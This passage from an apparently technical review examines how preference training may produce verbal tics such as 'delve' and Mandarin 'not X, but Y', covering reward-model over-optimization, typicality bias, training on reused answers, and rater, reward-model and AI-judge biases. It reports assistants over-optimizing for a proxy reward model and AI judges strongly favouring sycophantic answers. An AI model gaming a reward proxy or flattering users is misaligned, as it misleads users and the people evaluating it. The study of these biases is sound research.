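where the constants $A$ and $B$ depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. The curve peaks at $x = e^{A/B-1}$, and beyond that point the assistant gets better at pleasing the imitation judge and worse by the gold standard. Adding a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given distance from the start. In that experiment, the penalty affected how far the assistant travelled but did not lead it to better answers.

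The same rise and fall occurs in DPO and related methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve fit its results well when GPT-4 judged quality by comparing the models' answers with human-written ones. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. Developers therefore can't assume that suppressing one known shortcut will fix over-optimization.

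If this mechanism produced a verbal tic, adding the phrase to an otherwise unchanged answer would raise the reward model's score, but people shown both versions would have no preference. The phrase would also keep becoming more common late in training, after people's ratings of the answers had levelled off or begun to fall. Changing the comparison data should reduce the extra score the phrase earns. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a test of this kind. The researchers added pairs in which the answer with an exaggerated surface feature was labelled as worse, and further training on those pairs reduced the reward models' average miscalibration by 6.9%.

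This explanation would be less likely if people clearly preferred the version with the phrase, because the reward model's scores would then reflect real taste. It would also be less likely if the phrase was already as common before preference training as after it.

### A liking for familiar text

People may favour text because it feels familiar, without liking any particular phrase in it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this *typicality bias* and argue that it plays a central role in *mode collapse*, the tendency of trained assistants to give a narrow range of answers. Kirk and colleagues (2024, cited in Karouzos and colleagues) had already found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts.

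Zhang and colleagues measure familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to a text. They treat the reward as true quality plus a familiarity bonus of strength $\alpha$, leaving out a noise term that later cancels:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

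When many answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them, and training raises each reference probability to the power $\gamma$. This shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. Suppose the reference model chooses one verb in a sentence 30% of the time and five others 14% of the time each. With $\gamma = 2$, the leading verb rises to 48%, although no judge preferred it. Characters' names are a natural place to look for this effect, because the choice of name rarely makes a story better. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) gives "Elara" as the recurring name for the Gemma family of models and "Elias" for others.

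*Verbalized Sampling* tested for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. The researchers selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers had the same correctness rating, then measured how typical each answer was for two base models. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating than an answer one standard deviation less typical.

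That is a substantial effect, but the two answers may still have differed in clarity or completeness. If clearer text is also more typical, some of the measured bias is a preference for clarity. The estimates also cannot be put directly into the formula for $\gamma$, because the formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer and the test used the average per token. Using 0.57 directly with $\beta = 0.1$ would give an exponent of 6.7, but if every answer is 200 tokens long, the correct exponent is about 1.03. Even an exponent that close to 1 can matter for long answers, whose total log-probabilities may differ by hundreds of units. How much narrowing it would cause depends on how widely those totals vary.

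As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues also suggest asking the assistant for several answers along with the probability of each. This increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The remedy's success is weak evidence for the proposed cause, because asking for an ordinary list produces much of the increase. In their test on jokes, the average diversity score was 30.0 with a direct request, 58.8 when they asked for a list, and 62.5 when they also asked for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that the method performed about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse.

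A model's answers can also become more alike in meaning without becoming more alike in wording. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from different versions of Olmo 3 and measured variety of meaning and variety of wording separately. Meanings converged during post-training, but variety of wording mostly held steady or increased. On story prompts, the reasoning version's variety score fell from 0.54 to 0.20 for meaning and rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for wording. These measures compare answers to the same prompt, so they could miss a stock phrase that appears once in each answer to many different prompts. The results still show that measuring a loss of diversity is not a substitute for counting verbal tics.

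If typicality bias is at work, preference training should strengthen whatever wording the reference model already favoured in a given context, most of all where the alternatives are equally good. A tic that the reference model seldom used in the same context would be evidence against this explanation. Typicality bias seems unlikely to explain "calendar it" and the other odd word pairs that Clark and colleagues counted.

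The case would also be weaker if the narrowing turned out to have begun before preference training. Imitation alone can narrow a model's output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) shows this with small models trained on samples from an artificial language. Models that started from a concentrated distribution and saw few samples became less varied than the language itself.

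### A habit that spreads to other prompts

The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, so a bonus for a phrase in poems would not affect how the assistant explains tax law. But real assistants use the same parameters for every prompt, so training on one kind of request can change the answers to another. A reward model can also extend the bonus to prompts where no judge expressed a preference. The assistant is then rewarded for the phrase on both kinds of prompt, and the spread comes from the reward model.

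In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) identify a way the spread can happen inside the assistant. Before choosing each token, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and the last layer converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Li and colleagues found that preference training added nearly the same shift to the hidden state whatever the prompt, and for both winning and losing answers. The training objective depends on the difference between winning and losing answers, so training does almost nothing to correct a shift that moves both together. If the shift favours one token, that token becomes more likely whatever the prompt.

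Across 900 losing answers, the shifts pointed in almost the same direction, with median cosine similarities above 0.97 in each of six training runs (1 means identical directions). In one run, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B to rank driving decisions. It put the best option first in 99.5% of unseen lists, but when asked to write, it repeated the meaningless fragment "textt" in almost every answer. Fourteen of 17 base models failed in a similar way, some by cycling through forms of a word such as "collision". Adding the learned shift to an unmodified base model reproduced the failure, while adding random shifts of the same size did not.

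These breakdowns are much cruder than the overuse of "delve", and most came from a stronger ranking objective than standard DPO. Standard DPO also produced a shared shift, but it was only weakly aligned with any one token, and the model still wrote normally. Supervised training without ranking produced a shared shift too, so the shift alone is not a sign of preference training. Li and colleagues did not test whether a milder version makes an ordinary word somewhat more common across unrelated topics.

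Researchers could test for spread by rewarding a phrase on one kind of prompt and counting how often it appears on other kinds before and after training. An increase on the other prompts would support the mechanism, provided the reward model gave the phrase no bonus there. If the rate on those prompts did not rise, spread would not explain the habit. The experiment by Clark and colleagues comes close to this test, since pressure to be brief made a model drop "that" in phrases outside its training.

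### Answers reused as training data

A new model can pick up a tic from an older model's answers, and another round of preference training can strengthen it further. OpenAI describes this loop in the goblin case.

The earlier formula extends to repeated rounds if SFT reproduces the tic at the rate found in its examples, the resulting model becomes the new reference, and judges keep the same slight preference. Each round then multiplies the tic's odds by $e^{d/\beta}$, so $n$ rounds multiply them by $e^{nd/\beta}$. With the 52.4% preference, $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting share of 1%, the share rises to 2.6%, 6.5%, 15%, 32% and 55% over five rounds. Five rounds with this fairly strong penalty produce the same share as one round with a penalty one-fifth as strong. Fresh human writing slows the process considerably. If half the examples in each new round come from people who use the phrase 1%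 of the time, the share after five rounds is about 13%.

Reusing a model's answers can strengthen a habit even without reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues prove that when a developer generates several answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, the selection favours any feature that is common among high-scoring answers. Copying without selection doesn't favour any particular phrase, but it can still remove the alternatives. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, which found that repeatedly training models on generated text made rare outputs gradually disappear.

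Olmo 3 offers some indirect evidence that the source of the examples matters. After SFT on about 2.3 million examples written by two models, its reasoning version gave answers with 62% less variety of meaning than the base model's. The version trained on examples from a wider range of sources was 38% below the base model after its own SFT. Karouzos and colleagues think the difference arose because so few models wrote the reasoning version's examples. But the wider-source version started from the reasoning version after SFT, and the two sets of examples differed in more than the number of models that wrote them. The researchers also did not count individual phrases, so their result is more about variety than about verbal tics.

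If reuse caused a tic, the phrase would be more common in the SFT examples than in comparable human writing, and it would appear in the new model before any preference training. The new model would also share peculiarities with the model that wrote its examples. Removing the affected examples and repeating the training should make the phrase less common. Reuse would be a less likely cause if the SFT examples used the phrase no more often than people do, or if the tic first appeared during preference training. Researchers can test the loop by fine-tuning a model over several rounds on its own answers, with and without a judge selecting them. If the phrase became more common only when a judge selected the answers, the tic would depend on the judge's preference as well as on copying.

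## What human raters, reward models and AI judges prefer

Preference training can amplify a preference only if the judges have one. The 52.4% in the worked example comes from the second of two experiments in which Juzek and Ward had people choose between scientific abstracts that used different vocabulary. The experiments are some evidence that raters like the words assistants overuse, but much weaker evidence than the published statistics suggest.

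### The search for the source of "delve"

The first study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million PubMed abstracts and found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. From these, the researchers took the 50 with the largest increases, leaving out words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals.

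ChatGPT is unlikely to have picked up these words in initial training. It wrote "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with 3.2 times in preprint abstracts, 0.8 in a collection made up mostly of news, and 0.5 in Wikipedia articles and discussions. OpenAI has not published what ChatGPT learned from, but these collections probably resemble its initial training text more than they resemble the example answers in SFT, so the comparison does not rule out SFT as the source.

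To test whether the network's architecture was responsible, the researchers compared Llama 2's base model with the chat model Meta built on it, which has the same architecture. They measured each model's entropy per word, roughly its uncertainty about the next word as it processes a text. The base model's entropy was almost the same for human abstracts (1.616) and ChatGPT's (1.633), while the chat model's was clearly lower for ChatGPT's (0.886) than for human ones (1.051). This points to post-training, but the two sets of abstracts differ in far more than 21 words, and the chat model had been through both fine-tuning and RLHF. In Llama 3.1, even the base model had slightly lower entropy on ChatGPT's abstracts. The researchers did not test settings such as temperature.

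Finally, they recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts for the same paper. ChatGPT had written both, one with instructions to use four of the 21 words and the other with instructions to avoid them all. The 607 usable ratings slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). In half of the 30 pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence, and raters chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, raters were almost evenly split.

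The researchers suspect that some participants had learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. They split the pairs only after noticing how many began this way, so the result is exploratory. Forcing words into a text can also make it worse. One abstract, on spinal injuries, ends by claiming its findings "surpass previous knowledge", and a rater might reject that sentence without objecting to the word itself.

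### Words that become more common after post-training

For the second study, Juzek and Ward developed a more automatic way to find candidate words. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to Llama 3.2-3B Base and to Llama 3.2-3B Instruct, its post-trained counterpart, and had both models write the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in Base's text and 51.4 times in Instruct's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its text than in the original human-written second halves.

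The direction of these changes is clear, but the largest percentages are unreliable. Base wrote about 2.3 million words, so a rate of 0.6 per million means it used "nuanced" only once or twice. "Radar" also appears near the top of the list because several abstracts discussed radar and Instruct stayed on topic while Base did not.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six model families and 42,000 abstracts. They took a 50-word passage from each text and recorded whether a given word appeared in it. Let $H$, $B$ and $I$ be the shares of human, base-model and instruct-model passages that contain the word. Their measure of the shift is

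$$\min(I-H,\; I-B)\; -\; \max(0,\; B-H).$$

The first part is large only if the finished assistant uses the word much more than both people and the base model do. The second part subtracts any overuse already present in the base model. For example, if the share is 10% for people, 12% for the base model and 20% for the finished assistant, the smaller gap is 8 points, the base model's overuse is 2 points, and the shift is 6 points.

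Averaged over the six families, the shift was 7.5 points for "furthermore", 5.7 for "highlight" and 5.2 for "crucial". Base models already used "suggest" in 9.6 points more passages than people did, and instruct models in 9.3 points more, so post-training is a poor explanation for that word. Across the whole vocabulary, the instruct model was closer than its base model to human usage in five of the six families. When Juzek and colleagues counted only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), the base model was closer in four. Post-training seems to have made these models' use of grammatical words more human-like while increasing several models' use of particular content words, which readers notice.

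Juzek and colleagues' measure, the Triangulated Preference Shift, cannot isolate the effect of preference training, because the instruct models had also been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Juzek and Ward had earlier argued that preference training was the most plausible cause of word overuse in Llama, since no other difference between Base and Instruct was known to produce it. That argument is weak because the example answers used in SFT could have been written by another model that already overused the same words.

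The generation method may also affect the size of the shifts. Juzek and colleagues had every model always choose the most probable next token. With that setting, a model uses the same word every time a given context recurs, even if that word is only slightly more probable than the alternatives, whereas an assistant that samples its words would sometimes use another.

### Which abstracts raters chose

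To test whether raters favour the words, Juzek and Ward needed pairs of abstracts that differed in little besides vocabulary. They used GPT-4o to reduce 50 real abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct to write 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They dropped any that contained one of the original 21 words or fell outside 90 to 110 words. They scored each remaining abstract by adding up the percentage by which Instruct used each of its words more than Base, then dividing the total by 1,000. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring abstracts on each topic and kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score, making small adjustments to match their length.

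Nobody had forced the words into these abstracts, so this experiment avoids the main weakness of the first study. But it can't show whether raters like "delve", because Juzek and Ward had filtered that word out.

Developers often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries there where English is widely used. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The researchers excluded 187 (46.8%), most for failing attention checks and the others for answering too few items or too quickly. The remaining 213 gave 4,039 usable ratings, of which 52.4% favoured the high-scoring abstract.

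In pairs containing "nuanced", raters chose the high-scoring abstract 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. One use of the word adds 8.3 points to an abstract's score, more than the average high-scoring abstract's total of 7.2. If raters' liking increased with the score, they should have chosen the high-scoring abstract most often in these pairs. The percentages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word, too few to rule out that some other difference between the abstracts explains the result. Juzek and Ward, who had not planned this comparison, suggest that the word may have stood out and put raters off.

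Even in the other pairs, raters may have been responding to something that tends to accompany the words. Juzek and Ward read through the pairs and found no obvious candidate, but they mention sentence patterns such as "It's not about X, it's about Y" as a possibility.

### How certain the 52.4% is

Juzek and Ward's main test, a chi-square test (p < 0.01), treats the 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person supplied up to 20 of them and each pair of abstracts received about 135. If one abstract in a pair is better written, the ratings of that pair will tend to favor it for a reason unrelated to vocabulary.

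A second analysis, a mixed model, was meant to allow for differences between people and between pairs. Its estimate is 0.524 with a z-score of 33.2, which looks overwhelming. But that score compares 0.524 with zero, and a result of zero would mean that nobody ever chose the high-scoring abstract. The relevant comparison is with 0.5, the result if raters had no preference. Juzek and Ward don't report that test, but their figures are enough to calculate it:

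$$\text{standard error} = \frac{0.524}{33.2} \approx 0.0158, \qquad z = \frac{0.524-0.5}{0.0158} \approx 1.5.$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.13 and a 95% interval from 49.3% to 55.5%, which includes 50%, or no preference. The calculation assumes that choices of the high-scoring abstract were coded as 1 and choices of the other as 0. The paper doesn't state the coding, but the estimate equals the raw share of 52.4%, as it would under that scheme.

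Even this may understate the uncertainty. The model's estimate of the variance between participants is 0.104. With 213 participants, that variance alone would produce a standard error of about 0.022, larger than the 0.0158 implied for all sources of error combined, possibly because the software treated each participant as a new person for every pair. With a standard error of 0.022, the z-score would be about 1.1.

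These results don't show that raters are indifferent. A preference too slight for this experiment to establish could still produce a conspicuous habit through preference training. With $\beta = 0.1$ in the formula for the optimum of that training, a true preference at the bottom of the interval would reduce the odds of using the favoured vocabulary by about a quarter, while one at the top would multiply them by nine. Recruiting more raters for the same abstracts would help only a little, since most of the uncertainty in the reported model comes from having just 30 pairs.

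Juzek and Ward offer two explanations for the preference, if it is real. The first is that raters tend to be young. Almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before assistants existed, so the models may have accelerated a change that was under way among younger speakers. The second is that raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality because checking the content is slower. If so, excluding people who answered too quickly may have removed some of those who behaved most like real raters.

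### Did African English give ChatGPT "delve"?

A more specific explanation became popular in April 2024. *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (Willison, 2024) summarises Guardian journalist Alex Hern's theory. Companies such as OpenAI often outsource data annotation to countries like Nigeria, where people have excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian writing has a slightly different vocabulary, so raters there might prefer answers that use it, and RLHF would pass that preference on to ChatGPT.

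Shortly before, the investor Paul Graham had written on X that the word "delve" in an email sent to him was a sign that ChatGPT had written the message. Many Nigerians objected. Pulse Nigeria quotes the author Elnathan John, who mocked the idea that nobody used such a basic word in real life and invited Graham to Nigeria. According to TheCable, some users worried about how such remarks would affect international students, while others said they preferred the simplicity of American English. The replies are good evidence that some Nigerians consider "delve" an ordinary word, but much weaker evidence of how often Nigerians use it. They also don't show which of two answers a Nigerian rater would choose.

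The theory holds only if African workers rated the relevant models, use "delve" more than other English speakers, prefer answers containing it for that reason, and changed the models through their choices. Reporting supports the first condition in general terms. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers* draws on interviews with people in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa who train models like ChatGPT, though training work can include tasks other than choosing between answers.

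The evidence on usage is mixed. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any one variety in the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most varieties. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, compared the written part of the corpus's Nigerian section with a much larger American collection. "Delve" was about four times as frequent in the Nigerian text, but it appeared only five times in roughly 400,000 words. That rate, about 12 per million, is far below the 183 per million at which ChatGPT-3.5 wrote "delves" in abstracts. The genres differ, but imitating Nigerian English alone would probably not produce such a high rate. Training would also have had to amplify the difference.

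Neither experiment by Juzek and Ward tests whether African raters prefer "delve". The raters in the first were Indian and, if anything, disliked the word. Most raters in the second were African, but the abstracts they saw did not contain it. The second experiment also had no comparison group from Europe or North America, so even a firm result would not have shown that the preference was regional. Showing Nigerian and American raters pairs of answers that are identical except that one uses "delve" and the other a close synonym would test this part of the theory directly.

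Chooi looked for the effect on models instead, using a change in the labour market. Between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the annotation company Scale AI closed its Remotasks platform in Nigeria. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, in which case Nigerians may have helped to train the first model but not the second. He generated text from the base and post-trained versions of both and counted every pair of adjacent words. He then used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common, to calculate

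$$\Delta = \text{distance from American English} - \text{distance from Nigerian English}.$$

A rise in $\Delta$ means that a model has moved towards Nigerian English relative to American English. The two base models had similar values. Post-training raised $\Delta$ for Llama 2 and lowered it by a smaller amount for Llama 3.1. Word pairs such as "it is" and "is not" contributed to the rise, while "it's a" and "it's not" contributed to the fall. This fits research that Chooi cites, according to which formal language without contractions is a mark of education in Nigerian English.

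It also fits other explanations. Meta may have changed the example answers between the two models, or aimed for a more relaxed tone. The two human collections differ in content as well as dialect, which Chooi calls a key limitation. The American text may have been more conversational, since the word pairs that distinguish it include "do you" and "i was".

The counts of "delve" don't support the theory. After post-training, the word's frequency was 31 per million in Llama 2 and 49 per million in Llama 3.1, which supposedly had no Nigerian raters. These rates come from seven and twelve occurrences, which Chooi concludes are too few to settle the matter. His study therefore offers some evidence that raters can affect how formal a model is, but almost none that Nigerian English explains "delve".

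### What reward models learn from the choices

A reward model trained on human choices may learn something other than what the raters wanted, and the classic example is a preference for length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* reports that Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that longer answers tended to win in preference datasets. *From Lists to Emojis*, by Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues, found that preference models commonly favoured lists, emojis and other formatting, and that training easily amplified these biases.

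People might choose a longer answer because it contains more information, so a correlation can't show whether they like length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* therefore used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For each of five features, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. Each exaggerated answer was then rewritten without the feature, so that both answers in the final pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the paper compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

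| Feature | Exaggerated version of an answer about exercise | How the models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | One long, padded sentence about "consistent physical activity" | Models chose it 60.1% of the time; AI judges differed from people especially often |
| Lists | The same benefits, numbered | Models chose it 89.5% of the time; reward models disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs |
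| Jargon | "Hemodynamic homeostasis" in place of healthy blood pressure | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of pairs |
| Vagueness | Many general benefits and no specific ones | Reward models disagreed with people on more than half of pairs; AI judges also differed strongly |
| Sycophancy | Praise for an "insightful question" | Reward models chose it about as often as people did; AI judges chose it far more often |

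Some disagreement is unavoidable, because three votes are a rough measure of what people prefer. But on jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority vote more than half the time, which is worse than chance. On sycophancy, they chose the flattering answer about as often as people did but disagreed with them on roughly 40% of pairs, so they often preferred flattery on different pairs.

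The reward models' preference for jargon may have come from their training data. All four learned from the same collection of preference data, Skywork, whose labels the paper treats as human choices. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained any. But when people saw pairs that differed mainly in jargon, they liked the answer with more of it less. Perhaps the reward models learned to treat technical words as a sign of expertise. Across the five features, the amount of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

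A reward model that favours lists, by contrast, is reproducing a real human preference, at least for the short questions in this experiment. In the training data, answers with a list beat answers without one 65.5% of the time, and people preferred lists even more strongly when the answers were otherwise similar. An assistant trained on this reward model might still use lists where prose would be better, but this would be partly due to the raters' own preference.

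Testing raters alone therefore cannot rule out feedback training as the cause of a verbal tic. But the researchers in this experiment used jargon far cruder than a single fashionable word, and did not test individual words.

The extra training that lowered the reward models' average miscalibration reduced some of these biases but overcorrected others. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. It rose by about four points on sycophancy and nearly five on lists because the models now undervalued these features, which people sometimes like.

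### What AI judges add

When a language model compares the answers, the preferences no longer come directly from people, although the model may have absorbed some human taste in training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested three such judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They shared some of the reward models' biases, such as favoring vague answers too much. They differed most from people on flattery, preferring the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. All three models are now old, and newer judges could behave differently.

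In this experiment, AI feedback and human feedback both favored lists. Reward models and AI judges exaggerated the biases toward length and vagueness, so replacing human raters with an AI judge would not remove them. It would also add a strong preference for flattery, which appeared in the judges but not in the people or, on average, in the reward models.

An AI judge can also be more consistent in its mistakes. Human raters favour different words, and some of those differences cancel out over thousands of comparisons. If a developer uses one model to label every pair, any quirk in its judgments affects the whole dataset. Using several unrelated judges should reduce the effect of quirks that only one of them has, but not of a bias they all share.

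AI judges may also show *self-preference*, a tendency to favour their own answers or text written in a similar style. This would matter especially for verbal tells because, if the judge and the assistant come from the same family of models, the phrases the assistant already uses most are likely to be the most familiar to the judge. By the reasoning behind typicality bias, the judge would tend to reward those phrases, and each round of training could make them more common. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* does not measure self-preference, because a language model wrote both answers in every pair.

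An AI judge may choose its own answers because they are better, so a test for self-preference has to control for quality. Researchers would need pairs of answers that people rated equally good, one from the judge and one from an unrelated model. A third model could then reword both answers without changing their content. If the judge favoured its own answers before the rewording but not after, it would have been favouring the wording, and the phrases that disappeared would be the first candidates for a tic that AI feedback could spread.

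## Where in training the habits appear

If a judge likes a phrase, preference training could have spread it. To find out whether it did, researchers can give the same prompts to an open model's *checkpoints*, the versions its developers saved after each stage of training, and count the phrase in the answers. *Represented but misread* lists the base model of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and its checkpoints after SFT, DPO and a final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

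Suppose a phrase appears in 2% of the base model's answers, 3% after SFT and 12% after DPO. Most of the rise happened during DPO. Comparing only the base model with the finished assistant, as Juzek and Ward did with Llama, could not have shown this.

Comparing checkpoints works well when a change is large. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compared the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 2 and found that the average number of bold passages per answer rose from about 1.1 to 6.1. The DPO checkpoint also answered short greetings such as "Hello" with about 34 tokens instead of 20. Something in the DPO stage clearly produced both changes. The evidence is less clear for turns of phrase.

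### A Mandarin contrast

Boggia argues that if preference tuning can make models use single words more often, it can do the same for a whole construction. Peng and colleagues looked for this in the Mandarin form *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), which Chinese commentators criticise much as English readers criticise its counterpart. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models, one each from the GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, GLM and Qwen families. They then compared the 5,285 valid answers with human writing that included community answers, exam responses and student essays.

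People used the construction 0.942 times per 10,000 Chinese characters. The models' rates ranged from 2.38 for GLM to 8.68 for DeepSeek, or 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. The human rate is based on only 38 occurrences. If these were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.67 to 1.30, and even at the top of that range GLM would use the construction 1.8 times as often as people. A difference in subject matter is harder to rule out, because the people were responding to different prompts. The counting rules probably understate the gap, because they included versions without a comma in human text but not in model answers.

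To separate needed uses from needless ones, Peng and colleagues turned their three categories (substantive, optional and defective) into a decision tree. One of their examples is a commentary on the footballer Lionel Messi's World Cup title. It claims that he took the title not because he finally won, but because he gave more than twenty years for this redemption. An annotator goes through the questions in order:

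1. Does the sentence conflict with the facts, attribute a view to someone who doesn't hold it, or derail the reader's understanding? If so, it is defective. The Messi sentence passes.
2. Can a reader recover what the sentence rejects and what it puts in its place? Again it passes.
3. Did anything in the context give a reason to reject X? Here it fails, because nobody had reduced the title to merely winning. The annotator stops and labels the use optional, of the "unlicensed" kind.
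4. Had it passed, the last question would have been whether the correction settles something still open. A use that only repeats a finished correction is optional too, of the "redundant" kind. Any use that passes every test is substantive.

In another example, a champion swimmer with a history of injury says that what flashed through her mind was not the moment she touched the wall, but every morning of the past years. This example is labelled substantive because a new champion would naturally think of the finish, and her injuries give her a reason not to. The difference between the two examples is small, and another reader might label them differently. Two people with a background in linguistics labelled 100 cases separately and agreed on the main category in 77. They would have agreed on some of these by chance, because nearly every case is either substantive or optional.

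Of 307 uses by the commercial models, 141 (45.9%) were substantive, 162 (52.8%) were optional and four (1.3%) were defective. The optional uses were split almost evenly between unlicensed and redundant ones. Half of the redundant uses came in the last 14% of the answer, often after a phrase announcing a summary, which suggests that models often repeat a contrast when they conclude.

People wrote needless contrasts too. After the researchers excluded five quoted or similar cases, 33 human uses remained: 21 substantive, 11 optional and one defective. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share of human uses that were optional runs from about 20% to 50%. OpenAI's Codex labelled the human uses and nobody reviewed its labels, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the models' uses and people then reviewed its work. The evidence that models use the form more often is therefore stronger than the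 evidence that a larger share of their uses is needless.

Unexpectedly, multiplying each density by its share of substantive uses gives roughly 2.4 needed contrasts per 10,000 characters for the average commercial model and 0.6 for people. The calculation is crude because the 307 uses are not a representative sample, but it suggests either that the models' prompts called for more corrections or that the tree's criteria for a needed contrast are loose.

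### Do the evaluators prefer the contrast?

Peng and colleagues rewrote the sentence containing the contrast in each selected answer. One version reversed the order to "Y, not X", and another kept only Y. Five reward models then scored the complete answers.

Three of them, FsfairX, Skywork and OffsetBias, usually scored the original above the reversed version. For optional uses, they scored the original higher in 68 to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The researchers also tested a subset, covering all kinds of use, of pairs that another model had scored identically on every general measure of quality. There, the three scored the original higher 73 to 78% of the time. ArmoRM was nearly neutral, at 55%, and InternLM2 tended to score the reversed version higher.

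Both versions in that comparison reject X, so it shows a preference for putting the rejection first. Deleting the rejection tests more directly whether the contrast itself raises the score. In the quality-matched subset, FsfairX, Skywork and ArmoRM scored the original above the version without the rejection 68 to 69% of the time, while OffsetBias and InternLM2 did so about half the time. Reward models therefore differ in which part of the construction they reward, and training on different ones could produce different habits.

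Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, compared the same versions. On the scale Peng and colleagues used, 0.5 is a tie, 0.75 a weak preference for the original and 1 a strong one. For unlicensed contrasts, Claude averaged 0.630 against the version with only Y, about halfway from a tie to a weak preference. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.519, barely more than a tie. Neither judge favoured the original noticeably more when the context called for the contrast, and Claude's average for these substantive uses was 0.632.

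The Claude result is especially informative because Claude had also labelled the uses. With the decision tree, it could separate unlicensed contrasts from substantive ones well enough for people to accept most of the distinction, but the distinction made no difference when it had to choose the better answer. It described the Messi sentence as "slightly odd logically" and still preferred it because it read smoothly and passionately. The finding depends on accurate labels, since errors would make a real difference between the categories harder to detect. If the finding holds, telling a judge to prefer the better answer is not enough, and a developer who wants fewer needless contrasts would have to ask the judge directly whether each contrast is needed.

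### From base model to DPO

For the checkpoint test, Peng and colleagues gave the same 1,061 prompts that the commercial models had answered to 12 versions of five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. All five had a base model and an SFT checkpoint. Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 (an openly documented assistant built on Llama 3.1) also had a DPO checkpoint.

The construction became more frequent at all seven steps. The table gives each change in occurrences per 10,000 characters, this time counting all characters, including punctuation and spaces.

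| Family | Base to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | no DPO checkpoint tested |
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| Olmo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | no DPO checkpoint tested |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | no DPO checkpoint tested |

In both families with a DPO checkpoint, DPO added more than SFT had, as one would expect if preference training strengthened the habit. But the changes are small, and Peng and colleagues report no margins of error. At least two of the SFT results are also fragile. The researchers included answers cut off by the length limit, and without those the Olmo 2 result reverses, with the SFT checkpoint using the form less than the base model. Much of MiMo's density comes from repetition in a few answers.

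Peng and colleagues then looked for a cause in the preference data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 2. The construction is extremely rare in both datasets, which are not limited to Chinese. Among 271,958 Tülu 3 pairs, 86 winning answers and 75 losing ones contained it. That makes it 14.7% more common in winning answers, but the difference is only 11 answers. Among 376,910 Olmo 2 pairs, the counts were 253 and 200, a difference of 26.5%. The two results are not separate confirmations, because almost all of Tülu 3's prompts also appear in Olmo 2's data.

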